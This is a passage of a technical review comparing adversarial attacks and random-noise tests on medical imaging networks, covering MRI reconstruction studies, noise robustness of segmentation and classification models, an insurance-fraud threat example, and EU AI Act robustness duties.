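Suppose $H$ has 10,000 singular directions, one with a singular value of 10 and 9,999 with a singular value of 1. An attack of length 1 moves the image by 10. Noise of length 1 moves it by $\sqrt{(100 + 9{,}999)/10{,}000}$, or about 1.005. The noise typically has a component of only 0.01 along the sensitive direction, which $H$ stretches to 0.1, adding little to the total. Without the sensitive direction, a noise test would give 1 instead of 1.005, a difference few testers would notice.

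The gap between worst-case and random amplification depends on how unequal the singular values are. It disappears when they are all equal and is largest, a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, when only one is nonzero, as with the score of a linear classifier.

Large singular values arise when a scanner records some pattern weakly. If the measurements contain the pattern at a tenth of its true strength, a method that restores it must multiply it by 10, along with any error that resembles it. If two knees differ by 1 as images but only by 0.1 in their measurements, any method that reconstructs both correctly, including a network, has an amplification of at least 10 between them. Part of the sensitivity to attacks is therefore unavoidable for any method that recovers fine detail.

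How much a network amplifies an error also depends on the image and on the error's size, so a tester has to use an attack to search for the worst case.

### Severe artefacts from tiny changes

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, which appeared in a journal in 2020, tested six published networks, four for MRI and two for CT. They looked for a small change $r$ to the image that would greatly alter the reconstruction $f$, by climbing the gradient of

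$$\frac{1}{2}\|f(y + Ar) - x\|_2^2 - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|_2^2.$$

The first term rewards damage and the second penalises size, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. (In some runs they replaced $x$ with the network's own clean reconstruction.)

Adversarial perturbations caused severe artefacts in three MRI networks and one CT network. For a network called Deep MRI, the search for a perturbation was stopped at three stages to give perturbations of increasing size. The largest distorted a heart scan so badly that a clinician would reject it at once. The smallest was invisible in the input, yet it produced artefacts that looked like plausible anatomy and were therefore more dangerous. For AUTOMAP, a heart-shaped detail drawn into a brain scan gradually disappeared from the reconstruction when small errors were added directly to the measurements.

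A classical method handled the same changes well. Antun and colleagues took this as evidence that the networks, not the reconstruction problem, caused the failures. But they had computed the changes to mislead the networks, so they tested the classical method only against a transferred attack. An attack computed for the classical method might have done much more damage. They also showed the damage in pictures, without numerical errors that others could compare with the effect of noise.

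A network's resistance to attacks did not predict how accurately it reconstructed unfamiliar details. Deep MRI preserved letters and playing-card symbols drawn into the scan, although it had never trained on them. A CT network called Ell 50, trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost them completely.

### Attacks and noise of equal size

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion after testing more than 25 networks they had trained themselves. They set the L2 norm of the measurement error as a percentage of the measurements' norm, then compared the worst error they could find with Gaussian noise of the same size. They also attacked TV minimisation directly. Because it has no simple formula to differentiate, they wrote out its solver's steps as one long computation and took the gradient through that.

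In their most realistic experiment, they simulated single-coil measurements from knee scans in fastMRI, a public collection. For each 102,400-pixel image, they kept 17,178 measurements along 50 lines through the centre of the Fourier data. The table gives the distance between the reconstruction and the true image as a percentage of the true image's norm, averaged over 30 images. The error added to the measurements is 2.5%.

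| Method | No added error | Gaussian noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV minimisation | 8.39 | 8.65 | 12.96 |
| UNet | 8.18 | 8.27 | 9.84 |
| Tiramisu (post-processing) | 7.97 | 8.07 | 10.16 |
| ItNet (unrolled) | 7.08 | 7.22 | 9.20 |

All the networks did better under attack than TV. For ItNet, the attack added about 15 times as much error as noise did, and for TV about 18 times as much, so the gap between noise and attacks is not unique to networks.

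These increases are not amplification factors, because each method already has an error of 7% to 8% without any attack, which partly masks the error the attack adds. The amplification is easier to measure in an experiment on synthetic images of ellipses, where the error without an attack was only 0.4% for TV and 1.5% for ItNet. Attacks that changed the measurements by 8% raised the error to 20.7% for TV and 19.0% for ItNet, an amplification of roughly 2.5 in both cases. Gaussian noise of the same size raised it to only 5.5% and 2.5%. Genzel and colleagues describe the gap between noise and attacks as comparable for networks and classical methods. In this experiment, the ratio of attack error to noise error is about twice as large for ItNet, but only because noise affects ItNet less. A test with noise alone would have shown a large advantage for ItNet, but attacks nearly eliminate that advantage.

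The attack on ItNet produced false ellipses in the reconstruction, and the same ellipses appeared when the researchers gave the altered measurements to TV. The attack had evidently added a real signal to the measurements that any accurate method would show. Changes computed for TV did not carry over to the networks.

The comparison may not show the worst case for either TV or the networks. The attack on TV used a gradient from a shortened version of TV's solver, so a better attack might have harmed TV more. The researchers acknowledge that their search could also have missed worse errors for the networks.

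Changing the sampling pattern clearly reduced robustness. With the parallel lines that the fastMRI challenge uses, attacks caused visible line-shaped artefacts in reconstructions from both TV and a Tiramisu network, although this pattern kept more of the data (about 23% instead of 17%). Parallel lines leave whole groups of image features almost unmeasured, so small changes to the measurements can look like large changes to those features.

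A stable reconstruction also doesn't protect a classifier that uses it, because the classifier has a decision boundary that a small change in the image can cross. Genzel and colleagues reconstructed handwritten digits from compressed measurements and passed them to a classifier. Attacks on the measurements changed the classifier's answer while the digits stayed recognisable. This happened with both network and total variation (TV) reconstructions.

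### Noise in training

Genzel and colleagues attribute much of their networks' robustness to jittering, a form of noise training in which they added fresh Gaussian noise of varying strength to the measurements in each pass through the training data. When they trained an ItNet for digits without jittering, the error under attack grew abruptly at about 15% added error. A UNet for CT also became clearly less robust without it.

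Their explanation is that researchers usually make training data by taking a complete scan, computing an image from it and then deleting some of the measurements. The remaining measurements match the image exactly, including its noise, so the network can learn a rule that is accurate only when there is no measurement error. They conclude that Gaussian noise in training "seems sufficient" for resistance to other errors, including adversarial ones. MRI reconstruction would then differ sharply from classification and segmentation, where the lumbar disk networks still had almost no resistance to attacks after training with noise.

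AUTOMAP is a problem for this explanation. Genzel and colleagues believed that the networks in the earlier study had trained without noise, but Antun and colleagues state that AUTOMAP's training measurements had white noise added, and AUTOMAP still failed badly. Training with noise was therefore not enough by itself to make the network robust, though the noise may have been too weak or of the wrong kind.

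Krainovic and colleagues worked out when jittering gives the best possible protection. They compare two training objectives for a reconstruction $f$:

$$R_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|e\|_2 \leq \epsilon}\|f(y+e) - x\|_2^2\right], \qquad J(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\|f(y+w) - x\|_2^2\right].$$

Adversarial training is meant to minimise $R_\epsilon$, the average error under the worst change of length up to $\epsilon$. $J$ is the average error under added Gaussian noise $w$, and it takes much less computation than $R_\epsilon$.

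Their main theorem covers denoising, where $A$ changes nothing and the task is only to remove noise. The signal lies in a known subspace. The best robust linear denoiser projects the data onto that subspace and then shrinks the result by a factor $\alpha$. If the average squared length of the signal is 1 and that of the noise inside the subspace is $v$, then for $\epsilon$ below 1 and many dimensions

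$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+v}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{v}}{\sqrt{1+v-\epsilon^2}}\right).$$

If $v = 0.25$, the best factor is $1/1.25 = 0.8$ without an attacker and 0.6 with an attacker who can add a change of length 0.5. The smaller factor reduces the worst-case squared error from 0.72 to 0.64 but raises the ordinary squared error from 0.20 to 0.25, so the more robust factor is less accurate when there is no attack.

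Jittering can produce the same denoiser. If the extra noise has an average squared length of 0.417 inside the subspace, the best factor is $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.417)$, which is again 0.6. For every attack size below the signal's length, some level of jittering gives exactly the robust solution.

This equivalence does not extend to general reconstruction problems. Krainovic and colleagues conjecture a formula for the best robust linear method for these problems and show that jittering generally gives a different method. A likely reason is that denoising exposes every direction of the signal equally, so a single noise level can shrink them all by the right amount. But in undersampled MRI, the attacker gains most from weakly measured patterns, and the right amount of shrinkage varies by pattern.

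Their experiments with UNets agree with the theory. Jittering was as effective as adversarial training for denoising photographs. For accelerated MRI and deblurring, it made the networks considerably more robust, but adversarial training could do better. They also cite a study by Gandikota and colleagues in which a deblurring network trained at constant noise levels remained sensitive to attacks with an L-infinity limit. Together, these results support jittering as a way to improve robustness with little computation, but calling it "sufficient" for MRI overstates its effect.

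Noise can also help after training. *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (2023) applies the idea of randomised smoothing to MoDL, an unrolled network that is sensitive to small worst-case changes, and reports better robustness to several kinds of perturbation.

### Classical methods under attack

The classical methods for combining measurements from several receiver coils can also fail. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations*, tested three of them on knee scans from 15 coils at four-fold acceleration:

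- CG-SENSE, which looks for the image that best fits the measurements by least squares.
- GRAPPA, which estimates each missing measurement from its neighbours.
- Compressed sensing, which looks for an image that fits the measurements and has a simple description in terms of wavelets.

They ran CG-SENSE for ten iterations, computed the gradient through all of them and took a single FGSM step. The step changed each pixel of the zero-filled image by at most 1/255 of the largest pixel value. The change was invisible, but the CG-SENSE reconstruction visibly failed. GRAPPA and compressed sensing also failed, although the attack had been computed for CG-SENSE. The result weakens the argument of Antun and colleagues, who had tested their classical method only against attacks computed for networks.

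The singular values explain why the attack was so powerful. Suppose the coils together record some pattern at a tenth of its strength. Least squares then multiplies an error in the raw measurements of that pattern by 10. The zero-filled image shows the pattern at a hundredth of its strength, because computing that image weakens it by another factor of 10, so an error added to the zero-filled image grows by a factor of 100. The attack looked tiny partly because Zhang and colleagues measured it in the zero-filled image. The corresponding change to the raw measurements could be ten times as large.

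Zhang and colleagues also attacked an unrolled network and passed the altered input through its parts separately. One learned clean-up step hardly changed the result, while one data-consistency step ruined it. Most of the damage in that network came from a linear calculation that classical methods also use. This seems to conflict with the finding that data consistency makes networks more robust, which came from Genzel and colleagues. However, Genzel and colleagues' network, ItNet, takes only a short step towards the measurements each time, whereas the unrolled network solves a least-squares problem, which divides by small singular values.

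Zhang and colleagues give no error figures and no comparison with noise, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Krainovic and colleagues report that Darestani and colleagues found classical methods about as sensitive as networks to worst-case changes, and the TV results in the knee experiment agree. This is consistent with TV's mathematical guarantee, which only limits the reconstruction error to at most some constant times the measurement error. The linear example with one singular value of 10 has the same kind of guarantee, with a constant of 10.

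### Attacks on the region that matters

An average over the whole image can hide a change in the few pixels that decide a diagnosis. In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (2022), Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues therefore aimed their attacks at regions marked as abnormal in fastMRI+, an annotated version of the fastMRI data. They attacked a UNet and an E2E-VarNet on multi-coil knee scans, using ten steps of PGD. The attack could change each coil's measurements by up to 2.5% of their norm, a scale similar to that of the real noise they measured in the dark background of the scans.

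In one example, the researchers attacked two networks with a 2% perturbation at eight-fold acceleration and assessed the images with a senior radiologist. The complete scan shows a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament, one of the main ligaments of the knee. Under attack, the UNet's image showed a thick, swollen ligament that could pass for an acute injury, and the E2E-VarNet's image showed what could pass for an old tear. When the researchers added the same perturbation to the complete set of measurements, the image barely changed.

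This partly explains the disagreement with Genzel and colleagues, who had noticed that the medically important centre of the knee stayed mostly intact under attack. Their attack maximised the error over the whole image rather than the centre specifically. When Morshuis and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, an attack targeting the marked region damaged it much more than a whole-image attack of the same size.

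The UNet and the E2E-VarNet deteriorated at a similar rate as measured by SSIM, although the E2E-VarNet scored higher throughout. The researchers had limited computing power, so they used reduced versions of both networks, with half the usual channels and, for the E2E-VarNet, 8 unrolled steps instead of 12. They expect the full versions to behave similarly but did not test them.

They also suggest that similar noise could plausibly occur in practice because the attack is about as large as thermal noise, but this doesn't follow. In the example with 10,000 directions, noise as long as the attack would have even half its length along the attacker's direction only if that component were 50 standard deviations above zero. Thermal noise is about as large as the attack in every scan, but it will practically never have the same pattern. To support the suggestion, the researchers would need to show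 that random noise of the same size also alters the ligament.

### Induced hallucinations

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, say their results contradict the resilience that Genzel, Macdonald and März reported. In their attack, they add a short white line to the centre of a clean reconstruction, then search for a change to the measurements that makes the network produce the line and leave the rest of the image unchanged. They ran the search for 150 steps against pretrained UNet and E2E-VarNet models and changed only the real part of each measurement, by at most one millionth.

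That limit depends on the units of the raw data, so the effect on the zero-filled image is more informative. The table gives the normalised root-mean-square error (NRMSE) between the clean and attacked versions, before and after the network. The last column, calculated from the fall in PSNR, shows how many times larger the difference became, relative to the brightest pixel.

| Network and scans | NRMSE, zero-filled | NRMSE, reconstructed | Growth implied by PSNR |
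|---|---|---|---|
| UNet, single-coil knee | 0.01 | 0.17 | 12 |
| UNet, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.23 | 12 |
| UNet, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.76 | 61 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.42 | 9 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.10 | 8 |

The errors vary widely around these averages. For the UNet on brain scans, the standard deviation of the NRMSE (1.07) is larger than the mean (0.76), so a minority of complete failures may account for much of the mean.

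The attack was strong but imprecise. A short line should hardly change the NRMSE of a whole image, so the large changes in the table mean that much of the image outside the line changed as well. Buğday and colleagues confirm this in their examples, where the knee joint changed shape and brains gained folds that did not exist. They take the final value of their objective, around $10^{-8}$ or less, as a sign of success, but that value also depends on the units of the data.

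The three studies of fastMRI scans differ in almost every choice that could affect the outcome:

| | Genzel and colleagues | Morshuis and colleagues | Buğday and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Own training, with jittering | Reduced UNet and E2E-VarNet, retrained | Pretrained UNet and E2E-VarNet |
| Scans | Simulated single-coil knee | Multi-coil knee | Single- and multi-coil knee, multi-coil brain |
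| Aim of the attack | Largest error in the whole image | Largest error in a marked region | A false line |
| Size of the attack | Up to 2.5% of the measurements | Up to 2.5% of each coil's measurements | 1% to 2% of the zero-filled image |
| Damage measured against | True image | Image from complete measurements | Clean reconstruction by the same network |
| Classical method attacked | Yes | No | No |
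| Noise of equal size | Yes | No | No |

The attacks are of similar relative size, so size alone probably doesn't explain the contradiction. The error measure explains part of it. A comparison with the true image includes the error the network makes even without an attack, which hides part of the attack's effect, while a comparison between two reconstructions shows the whole effect. But the results still differ after allowing for this. In the knee experiment of Genzel and colleagues, ItNet's average error was 7.08% before the attack and 9.20% after it, so the reconstruction can't have changed by more than the sum of the two, 16.3%, which is 6.5 times the size of the attack. Buğday and colleagues found that the attack grew by a factor of 8 or more in every case.

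The rest of the difference probably comes from the networks and the measurements. If the pretrained networks were trained without jittering, they would resemble the less robust versions that Genzel and colleagues trained for comparison. Multiple coils add weakly measured patterns that an attacker can use, and they can make a change look smaller in the zero-filled image than it is in the raw data. Buğday and colleagues noticed that multi-coil images were more severely distorted than single-coil ones. An experiment that changed one of these factors at a time could separate their effects, but none of the three studies ran one.

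Buğday and colleagues also conclude that noise alone can easily cause hallucinations. Their experiment doesn't support this, because they didn't test random noise of the same size. In the one study that did, Gaussian noise of 2.5% raised the networks' error on knee scans by no more than 0.14 percentage points.

Their detection test is more convincing. They compared each network's reconstruction with a TV reconstruction from the same measurements, hoping that a false structure would make the two disagree more than usual. The distributions of PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost completely, so a hospital couldn't rely on these scores to flag an attacked scan.

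### What remains disputed

In their review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), Heckel, Jacob and colleagues find no conclusive evidence that networks are more sensitive to worst-case changes than classical methods are. Buğday and colleagues read the literature as leaning towards the view that classical methods are stable and networks are not, but agree that there is no consensus. Their own study can't settle this because they did not attack a classical method. The direct comparisons by Genzel, Macdonald and März favour the networks, but cover only simulated single-coil scans and attacks on the whole image. A fair test would attack full-size networks and classical methods on the same multi-coil scans, target the diagnosed region, and include random noise of the same size as the attacks.

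It is also unclear how often harmful changes occur by chance. Antun and colleagues accepted that the artefacts they found might be rare and called for large statistical tests. Thermal noise is an unlikely cause, for the reasons given above, but patient movement is another possible one. Morshuis and colleagues rotated knee scans by up to 5 degrees in steps of 0.1 degrees and looked for the angle that did the most damage. For one scan, a rotation of 4.9 degrees made the ligament look fuzzy in the UNet's reconstruction, which could lead a doctor to diagnose a tear instead of a mild sprain. The rotations did less damage than the attacks on the measurements. But a rotation depends on a single angle, and a fairly wide range of angles lowered the SSIM substantially, so a patient could happen to lie at a harmful one.

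## Medical tests that use random distortions only

A test with random distortions estimates how often a network fails by chance. Several studies of medical networks use only this kind of test, because the researchers are concerned with poor images rather than attackers. The results are useful for assessing robustness to poor images but are weak evidence about adversarial robustness. One study calls its random noise "adversarial", which makes this limitation easy to miss.

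### Brain scans of patients with multiple sclerosis

Multiple sclerosis can shrink the brainstem. Doctors can track the loss by measuring the midbrain and the pons, two parts of the brainstem, on a single slice through the middle of the head. In *Deep Learning Framework for Automated MRI Planimetry in Multiple Sclerosis*, Mangesius, Schiefeneder and colleagues (2026) trained UNets to outline both parts. On 54 test scans from 22 patients, the average Dice score was 0.94 for the midbrain and 0.97 for the pons.

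They then added Gaussian or Rician noise at a range of signal-to-noise ratios. Accuracy stayed high under moderate noise and began to fall below a ratio of 15, a little below the range of 20 to 50 that they give as typical for clinical scans. During training they had shifted, rotated and zoomed the images but had not added noise.

The true tolerance may be somewhat more noise than a ratio of 15, because the scans already contained noise. If a scan starts at a ratio of 20 and the tester adds noise at a ratio of 15, the combined ratio is 12. At these levels, Rician noise in brain tissue is nearly Gaussian, so it hardly matters which of the two the tester adds.

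Each scan had its own noise limit, below which the segmentation worked well and above which it failed completely. Mangesius and colleagues counted a failure when the network returned an empty mask, with no pixel labeled as part of the structure. They plotted the rate of empty masks separately from the average Dice score, which is good practice because an average of 0.80 could mean 0.80 on every scan, or 0.94 on 85% of scans and 0 on the rest.

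A flat decision boundary would not produce a sharp limit, because the noise would have to become 2.3 times as strong to raise the error rate on a scan from 1% to 16%, and the rate would never exceed 50%. If nearly every draw above the limit causes a failure, the failures probably depend on the total amount of noise and not on the pattern of a particular draw. An attacker chooses the pattern, so a scan's noise limit may be a poor guide to how small a successful attack could be.

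An empty mask is easy to notice, but unusual anatomy caused a less obvious error. In a patient whose basilar artery pressed against the pons, the network labeled part of the artery as pons. The Type C attacks in the 2018 experiment were designed to produce a similar error, a plausible outline that is too large. Adding noise to ordinary scans would probably not have exposed this weakness.

### Nine networks for breast ultrasound

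Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Noise-robustness test for ultrasound breast nodule neural network models as medical devices*, propose using noise to evaluate products that help doctors read scans. They trained nine networks on 8,617 ultrasound images from a hospital in Ningbo, China. Three classified breast tumours as benign or malignant, three outlined them and three located them. The researchers tested the networks on 697 images from a separate public collection, adding increasing levels of Gaussian noise, salt and pepper noise (randomly chosen pixels turned white or black) or speckle noise. They drew the speckle noise, which imitates the grainy texture of ultrasound, from a gamma distribution.

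In tests by Jiang and colleagues, accuracy fell by about 5% to 40%, and combining two kinds of noise did much more harm. They averaged their results over 100 training and test runs, so chance differences between runs should matter less than in the 2018 experiment. They selected DenseNet, UNet++ and YOLOv5 as the most robust networks for the three tasks. These networks may not be the most robust under attack, since UNet outperformed SegNet on noisy brain scans but lost that lead when attacked.

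Their main argument for noise is that it lets a tester evaluate a product without knowing the structure of its network, whereas adversarial testing requires that knowledge. Noise does allow this, which matters in practice because a hospital or regulator can run noisy images through a commercial product it cannot inspect. But only white-box attacks require knowledge of the network. Bortsova and colleagues transferred attacks from other networks, and Dietrich and McShannon attacked a UNet without using its gradients.

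Jiang and colleagues also suggest that how a network's accuracy falls as noise increases could help reveal which architecture a sealed product uses. If this worked reliably, an attacker could use the same test to choose a similar source network for a transferred attack. They tested only three networks per task, which is too few to show whether the method is reliable.

### Rician noise described as adversarial

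Douglas and Vasheghani Farahani (2020), in *On the Similarity of Deep Learning Representations Across Didactic and Adversarial Examples*, used 1,000 brain MRI scans, half of them from people diagnosed with ADHD. An eight-layer network classified slices of these scans as ADHD or typical development. The researchers added Rician, chi-squared or Gaussian noise, scaled to the variance of the image, and called the results adversarial examples.

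Adding noise to every scan, at up to 0.2 of the image's variance, appeared to have little effect on accuracy. When only some of the scans had added noise, as might happen when a dataset combines images from several sites, accuracy rose and fell as the share of noisy scans changed, a pattern the researchers call a "w-curve".

This was a test of random noise by the definitions used here, because the noise did not depend on the network and nobody searched for a change that would cause errors. A reader who saw only the word "adversarial" and the small effect would wrongly conclude that the classifier had withstood an attack. Pagonis and colleagues found that random noise changed none of a brain tumour classifier's answers, while an attack of the same size changed most of them. The label could also make the uneven accuracy on mixed data look like a security flaw, when it may come from mixing noisy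 and clean scans.

The result may not even show robustness to unfamiliar noise. Douglas and Vasheghani Farahani describe the noisy scans as "augmentation", which suggests that the training data contained them too.

They defend calling random distortions adversarial by pointing out that not every adversarial example has a malicious origin, and that ordinary differences between scanners can also mislead a classifier. Both points are true, but a perturbation is adversarial because the network was used to compute it, whatever the intent. An engineer who attacks her own network to find its weaknesses is still using adversarial perturbations. They also call bounded noise the most studied form of linear adversarial perturbation, but FGSM perturbations are bounded without being random, and Gaussian and Rician noise have no upper bound.

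### What 10,000 draws without a failure establish

If a tester adds noise to one scan 10,000 times and the network is right every time, the failure rate for this scan and this kind of noise is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000}$, from the calculation for unanimous votes in randomised smoothing. It is a strong result for a hospital that expects such noise. Mangesius and colleagues report that their networks need 0.45 seconds per patient on an ordinary computer, so 10,000 draws would take only 75 minutes.

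The same result is much weaker evidence about the nearest error. For example, a test might add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel to a scan of 256 by 256 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Under the half-space formula, which assumes a flat boundary, a failure rate of 0.03% implies that the nearest error is at a distance of $0.05 \times 3.43$, or 0.17. A typical noise draw has a length of $0.05 \times 256 = 12.8$, about 75 times as far. The test therefore can't rule out an error that an attacker could reach by changing about 1,900 of the 65,536 pixels by one grey level each.

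The nearest error may well be farther than 0.17 away, since 0.03% is only an upper limit on the failure rate. But raising that figure to 0.34 would take about 900 billion draws without a failure, or around 13,000 years on the same computer. If the boundary isn't flat, even that many draws wouldn't guarantee anything about how far away the nearest error is.

The result also depends on how the tester divides the draws among scans. If 100 draws on each of 100 scans produce no failures, the average failure rate over these scans is still below 0.03%. For any single scan, however, the upper limit is about 3%, which under the half-space formula allows an error at a distance of 0.09.

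Extra noise draws also cannot make up for a small number of patients. If none of 22 patients had a scan that failed under noise, up to 13% of all patients could still have scans that always fail. This limit is serious for networks whose tolerance varies from scan to scan, as it did for those of Mangesius and colleagues.

### Failure rates under blur and changes in brightness

In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) argue that worst-case tests may represent real medical use less well than tests with random distortions. They recommend measuring probabilistic robustness, which is noise robustness with a limit on the size of the distortion. The distortion can be noise, blur or another defect.

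Two networks were tested on PathMNIST, a set of small images of bowel tissue in nine classes. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the clean images correctly. The table gives both networks' probabilistic robustness, in percent, for four of the six distortions.

| Distortion | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Motion blur | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| Colour saturation | 77.0 | 76.9 |
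| Brightness (+) | 62.8 | 67.9 |
| Brightness (−) | 76.8 | 77.0 |

Motion blur reduced accuracy by far the most. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but had almost no advantage under motion blur. Distortions that a badly focused or worn instrument can produce caused these large failures without any adversarial attack.

The fall in ResNet-18's accuracy from 90.7% to 40.2% under motion blur may understate the harm. Zhang and colleagues follow the protocol of *PRBench*, whose noise tests include only images that the network classifies correctly before noise is added. If they applied that rule here, ResNet-18 classified only about 36% of all images correctly under motion blur (40.2% of 90.7%).

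A hospital can combine a failure rate with the frequency of the fault to estimate the effect on overall accuracy. Suppose 1 slide in 100 is as blurred as the test images, and ResNet-18 classifies 36% of those correctly. Its accuracy over all slides then falls from 90.7% to about 90.1%. The laboratory can accept this loss, or reject blurred slides and scan them again. An attack that finds one harmful perturbation gives no such estimate, because it doesn't show how often that perturbation would occur.

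The estimate depends on the assumed distribution, so a hospital whose slides are blurred differently would need a new test. Zhang and colleagues did not test their networks against adversarial attacks or compare the scores with errors in a clinic. Their experiment shows that everyday distortions can seriously harm the networks' performance. They also argue that probabilistic robustness is the more practical measure, but their data do not establish this.

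These studies call any distorted image that the network gets wrong an adversarial example, even if the distortion was random. This is less misleading than calling the noise itself adversarial, because the studies state clearly that they measure a probability. But readers who compare these counts of adversarial examples with counts from an attack still need to check how each study found its errors.

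### Attackers who supply the images

Paschali and colleagues preferred attacks to noise as a benchmark, but many clinical systems would be difficult to attack. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* says attacks are generally not a major concern for clinical MRI, because the systems are usually closed and require a password. On a scanner that passes its measurements straight to a network, noise and patient movement are much more likely than attacks to cause errors.

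A password offers little protection when the attacker is an authorised user. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, give the example of an insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier identifies it as melanoma. The fraud could develop in stages:

1. A dishonest clinic submits a photograph of another patient's melanoma.
2. The insurer starts checking that each photograph shows the right patient.
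3. The clinic submits the genuine photograph with an imperceptible adversarial perturbation.

The third stage is technically feasible. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) had already successfully attacked classifiers of skin lesions, retina photographs and chest X-rays, using both white-box and transferred attacks. They note that such images can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect a substituted image. But an adversarial perturbation leaves those personal features intact.

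Drug trials could create a similar motive if regulators accept an algorithm's measurements as evidence that a treatment works. A company could then add perturbations to the images taken after treatment.

There is stronger evidence that people have a motive to attack medical classifiers than that they have done so. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues described medical fraud as a $250 billion industry and found rampant billing for more expensive services than doctors had provided, but they knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. Existing fraud shows that some people would benefit from misleading a classifier, although they may have easier ways to cheat.

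Finlayson and colleagues also stress that an adversarial perturbation has almost no chance of arising at random. This supports using noise tests to estimate accidental failures, but it also means that a good result on such a test can't reassure the insurer about deliberate attacks.

Some protection is possible without a more robust network. Finlayson and colleagues propose storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is taken, so that an investigator can detect any later change. This would expose the clinic in the example if it altered the photograph, but not a doctor who tries several camera angles and keeps the image that gives the desired answer, because that file was never altered.

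### Attacks as a measuring tool

Researchers also use adversarial attacks where they don't expect an attacker. Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, accept that malicious attacks on medical systems are rarely found in practice. They search for the worst case anyway, because average accuracy can hide rare errors, and a small, rare abnormality may be what the doctor is looking for.

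The attack searches for small features that disappear when a network reconstructs a knee MRI scan from incomplete measurements. In each round of training, it adds a small synthetic feature that the current network reconstructs badly. The training loss then gives extra weight to that feature so the network learns to preserve it. Unlike an ordinary adversarial perturbation, the feature is faintly visible and should appear in the output.

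To find out whether the training helped with real abnormalities, Calivá and colleagues had a radiologist mark lesions of the cartilage, meniscus and bone marrow in the scans. They then used a separate classifier to test whether these abnormalities were still recognisable after reconstruction. They report that the training reduced the number of abnormalities the classifier missed. They also call for synthetic features that look more like real lesions, since a network may lose an artificial feature that no patient would have.

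Random noise would be a poor substitute for this search because it almost never looks like a small lesion. A tester could instead insert random lesions to measure how often the network misses one. The search is more useful for finding the kinds of lesion the network misses most easily, and the two approaches could be combined.

### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act deals with accidental errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", against threats including adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to make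 a model make a mistake.

Scanner noise would naturally fall under paragraph 4 and a deliberate attack under paragraph 5. A developer who has tested only random distortions therefore has evidence relevant to the duty in paragraph 4 but very little for the duty in paragraph 5. Tests with attacks could be relevant to both, since a search like that of Calivá and colleagues can also reveal accidental errors.

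It is unclear whether the dishonest clinic in the insurance example counts as an "unauthorised" third party under Article 15, because it has permission to submit images. The article sets no minimum score for robustness to noise or attacks. It calls for the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Its requirement that developers declare a system's accuracy in the instructions does not mention robustness. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those used in machine learning.

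These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, the law moved the deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rules could change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the EU's medical device regulations, rather than the AI Act, the main framework for these products.
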